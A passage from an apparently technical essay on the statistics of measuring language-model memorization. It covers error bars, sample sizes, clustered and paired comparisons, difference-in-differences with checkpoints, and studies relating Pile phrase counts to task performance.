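Every interval in the table excludes zero, though the one for instructions barely does, so the tester has some evidence of memorization in all three categories. The factual result needs a more exact method because these formulas are unreliable when a rate is based on two passages out of 1,000.

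Ranking the categories is much harder. Safety-sensitive passages lead instructions by half a point, and the standard error of that lead is

√(0.97² + 0.58²) ≈ 1.1 points.

The 95% interval for the lead therefore runs from about −1.7 to 2.7 points, so the data are compatible with either category coming first. To find out how many passages would settle the matter, the tester adds up *p*(1 − *p*) for the four rates involved:

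0.0564 + 0.0384 + 0.0291 + 0.0050 = 0.1289.

With *n* passages in each set, the standard error of the lead is √(0.1289 / *n*). The interval excludes zero when 1.96 times this is less than 0.005, which requires

*n* > 0.1289 × (1.96 / 0.005)² ≈ 19,800.

The tester would therefore need about 20,000 passages in each of the four sets if the measured lead were exactly half a point. But if the true lead is half a point, sampling variation will make the measured lead smaller about half the time. For an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero, each set would need about 40,000 passages. Few testers could find that many matched hostile comments, so a test of ordinary size can detect memorization in each category but can't rank categories this close.

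Dividing the seen rate by the unseen rate changes the order again, giving ratios of 1.5 for instructions, 6 for safety-sensitive passages and 10 for facts. The ratio that Barmina and colleagues use to compare prompt settings would also put facts first if a tester applied it to seen and unseen rates. Subtracting the unseen rate from the seen rate gives the number of extra passages per hundred that the model reproduces after exposure, which is usually what matters for privacy or copyright. Dividing the rates measures how strongly exposure raises a passage's chances of being reproduced, but the ratio is very unstable when the unseen rate is low. With one unseen factual match instead of two, the ratio for facts would double from 10 to 20. Testers should choose between subtracting and dividing before they see the test results.

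### Related passages and noisy outputs

The calculation assumes that the passages are independent, which is not true if several come from one page. In the extreme case, a tester takes five passages from each page and the model always reproduces either all five or none. The 1,000 passages then provide only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the standard error of the lead rises from 1.1 to 2.5 points.

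The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for the similarity of scores within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each text, Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a test needs four times as many items to reach the reported precision.

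Resampling can also account for related items. The tester repeatedly draws random samples from the results, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies. Barmina and colleagues did this 10,000 times, keeping the ten outputs from each prompt together. For a corpus-based set, it makes sense to keep together all the passages from one page and any near-duplicates of that page.

Testers can reduce some of the noise without adding passages. Miller recommends using the model's probabilities instead of its sampled outputs where possible, because this removes the variation from sampling. He advises against making the output deterministic for the same purpose. In his example of true-or-false questions, with the probability of a correct answer spread evenly between 0 and 1, deterministic answers triple the variance of the scores. The shared test has this weakness because greedy decoding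 gives every passage a yes-or-no result. A tester could instead score each passage by *P*, the probability of its true continuation. The average of *P* is the expected share of passages that the model would reproduce in one random attempt at each.

When two models run on the same passages, pairing their scores by passage makes the comparison more precise. A passage that is easy for one model is often easy for the other, so the differences between their scores vary less than the scores themselves. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they add precision without extra resources. Seen and unseen passages are different texts, so pairing them helps only if each seen passage is matched with a similar unseen one.

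Another useful check is to run the whole analysis on a case where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes such a check, comparing two samples from the same model. Here, a tester could split an unseen set at random and treat one half as seen. If repeated splits give a "significant" difference much more than 5% of the time, the error bars are too small.

### When the two sets are unequal from the start

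Matching may still leave one set easier than the other, which biases the simple difference between seen and unseen rates. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, deal with this by using difference-in-differences, a method from economics. It needs a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the seen texts:

effect = (seen after − seen before) − (unseen after − unseen before).

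Suppose that an earlier checkpoint in the invented example already reproduced 3% of the instruction passages it would later train on and 2% of the unseen ones, and that the finished model reproduces 6% and 4%. The estimated effect of training is then (6 − 3) − (4 − 2) = 1 point. This is half the simple difference of 6 − 4 = 2 points, because a 1-point gap existed before the model had trained on any of the passages.

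This method requires that, without training on the seen texts, the model would have improved equally on both sets, even if one set is easier than the other. That could fail if models improve faster on formulaic text and one set contains more of it. The earlier checkpoint must also come before every copy of the seen texts, because otherwise the model has already learned from some copies and the estimate is too low. The method is therefore best suited to texts that occur once in a corpus with a published training order.

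Lesci and colleagues applied it to Pythia, using the log probability of each text as the score. They found that larger models memorized more strongly and for longer, and that smaller models predicted the pattern in larger ones well. A tester could therefore try a three-way comparison on a small model before paying to run it on a large one.

### How four tasks relate to the Pile

Exact continuation suits passages but reveals little about how a model translates or solves problems. In *Generalization V.S. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that works across tasks. They paired short phrases from a task's input with phrases of similar meaning from its answer, such as "the vote in the" and "la votación en el" in translation. They then counted the documents in the Pile that contain both phrases and divided by the number that contain the input phrase. This gives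 a rough probability that a document containing the input phrase also contains the answer phrase.

They compared these values with the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the same answer phrases. They measured memorization as the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the phrases fall in the same order on both and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Task | Relation to phrase counts in the Pile | Effect of larger models |
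|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, factual questions | Strongest, with a correlation above 0.35 for three-word phrases | Correlation rises |
| MMLU, general knowledge | Weaker, and mostly in subjects that depend on facts | Correlation falls |
| WMT, translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur in the Pile |
| GSM8K, mathematics problems | Not significant | Less agreement with the counts |

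Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorization for factual questions and more on generalization for reasoning and translation. This is plausible, but their comparison has the same problems as a comparison of raw rates. TriviaQA has far more matching phrases in the Pile than the other tasks. When nearly all of a task's phrases are rare, their counts vary little, and the task's correlation may be low for that reason alone. The Pythia models also solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so they are weak evidence about how models reason.

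Wang and colleagues then tested whether the wording of a prompt can favour memorization or generalization. They had GPT-4o rewrite the instruction for a task repeatedly and told it how often the three-word phrases in each rewrite occurred in the corpus. In one version they aimed for common phrases, to encourage memorization, and in the other for rare ones, to encourage generalization. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

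| Model | TriviaQA, common phrases | TriviaQA, rare phrases | GSM8K, common phrases | GSM8K, rare phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 17.0 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion, instruction-tuned | 23.5 | 23.2 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 28.7 | 23.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 36.4 | 29.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| OLMo, 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 29.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

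Most of the TriviaQA differences are much too large to be due to chance, since the test has about 10,000 questions. The GSM8K differences all favour rare phrases, but the largest is 1.6 points. Miller's formula for independent results gives that difference a standard error of about 1 point on 1,319 test problems, so its confidence interval includes zero.

Differences in clarity could also explain the TriviaQA result. For OLMo, the common prompt asked for a single word or concise phrase, while the rare one asked for a clear and specific word or brief phrase. The scoring accepted only exact matches, and asking for a single word may lead the model to add less to its answer. With one prompt of each kind, the experiment can't separate the effects of familiarity and clarity. A better test would use several rewordings at each level of familiarity, all specifying the same answer format. Instruction-format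 prompts need the same care, because paraphrasing them changes both how common and how clear the wording is.

### Why a correlation between items is not enough

A correlation between items' memorization scores and behaviour scores does not by itself show that memorization caused the behaviour. A model may answer questions correctly more often when it can also recite the source passage, but both could happen because the subject is famous. Famous subjects have more copies of their passages, are described more often in other words and have easier questions, so the model might answer just as well if it had never memorized that particular passage.

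Corpus counts have the same weakness. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite work by Kandpal and colleagues that found a clear relationship between how often two names occur together in a corpus and how well a model associates them. But the names that occur together most often also tend to appear in well-known facts, which a model can learn or infer in many other ways.

With safety-sensitive prompts, the choice of prompts creates part of the correlation between memorization and harm. Suppose a model reproduces 30 of 1,000 hostile comments, and readers judge 27 of those 30 outputs harmful (90%), compared with 30% of the other 970. The reproduced text is hostile because the tester chose hostile comments, so the difference doesn't show whether memorizing abuse makes a model more abusive. A better test would measure memorization on the comments and harm on separate prompts. Even then, a link between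 the two might come from the comments' subject or forum rather than from memorization.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their main results are only correlations. They also estimated the influence of up to 50 documents on each test example by comparing how the document and the example would each change the model's weights. Documents with both phrases of a pair had more estimated influence than those with only the answer phrase, and the influence was greatest for TriviaQA. This supports their account, but the estimates come from existing checkpoints, and nobody tested the effect of removing the documents. Random insertion, as in Hubble, would show whether exposure changed the behaviour. It would not by itself show that verbatim memorization was the cause, because a model can learn facts, wording and tone from the same exposure.

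### No study yet covers all three

No published study appears to have built factual, instruction-format and safety-sensitive sets from one corpus and tested them under one protocol. Several come close.

| Study | What it compares | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Seen and unseen questions on facts, mathematics and code | Safety-sensitive prompts, and unseen facts from the same sources as the seen ones |
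| Shi and colleagues | Matched seen and unseen text of nine types, including forum answers and chats | Safety-sensitive text and any measure of behaviour |
| Barmina and colleagues | One measure of copying across five ways of prompting | Separate sets for each kind of content |
| Wang and colleagues | Four tasks against counts from one corpus | Safety-sensitive prompts and a seen-minus-unseen difference |
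| Wei and colleagues | Randomly inserted passages, biographies and benchmark questions | Everyday requests and harmful text |

A tester can't directly compare published rates across the three kinds of prompt, because the studies use different models and corpora. They also define memorization differently, from a 50-token match to a correlation with phrase counts.
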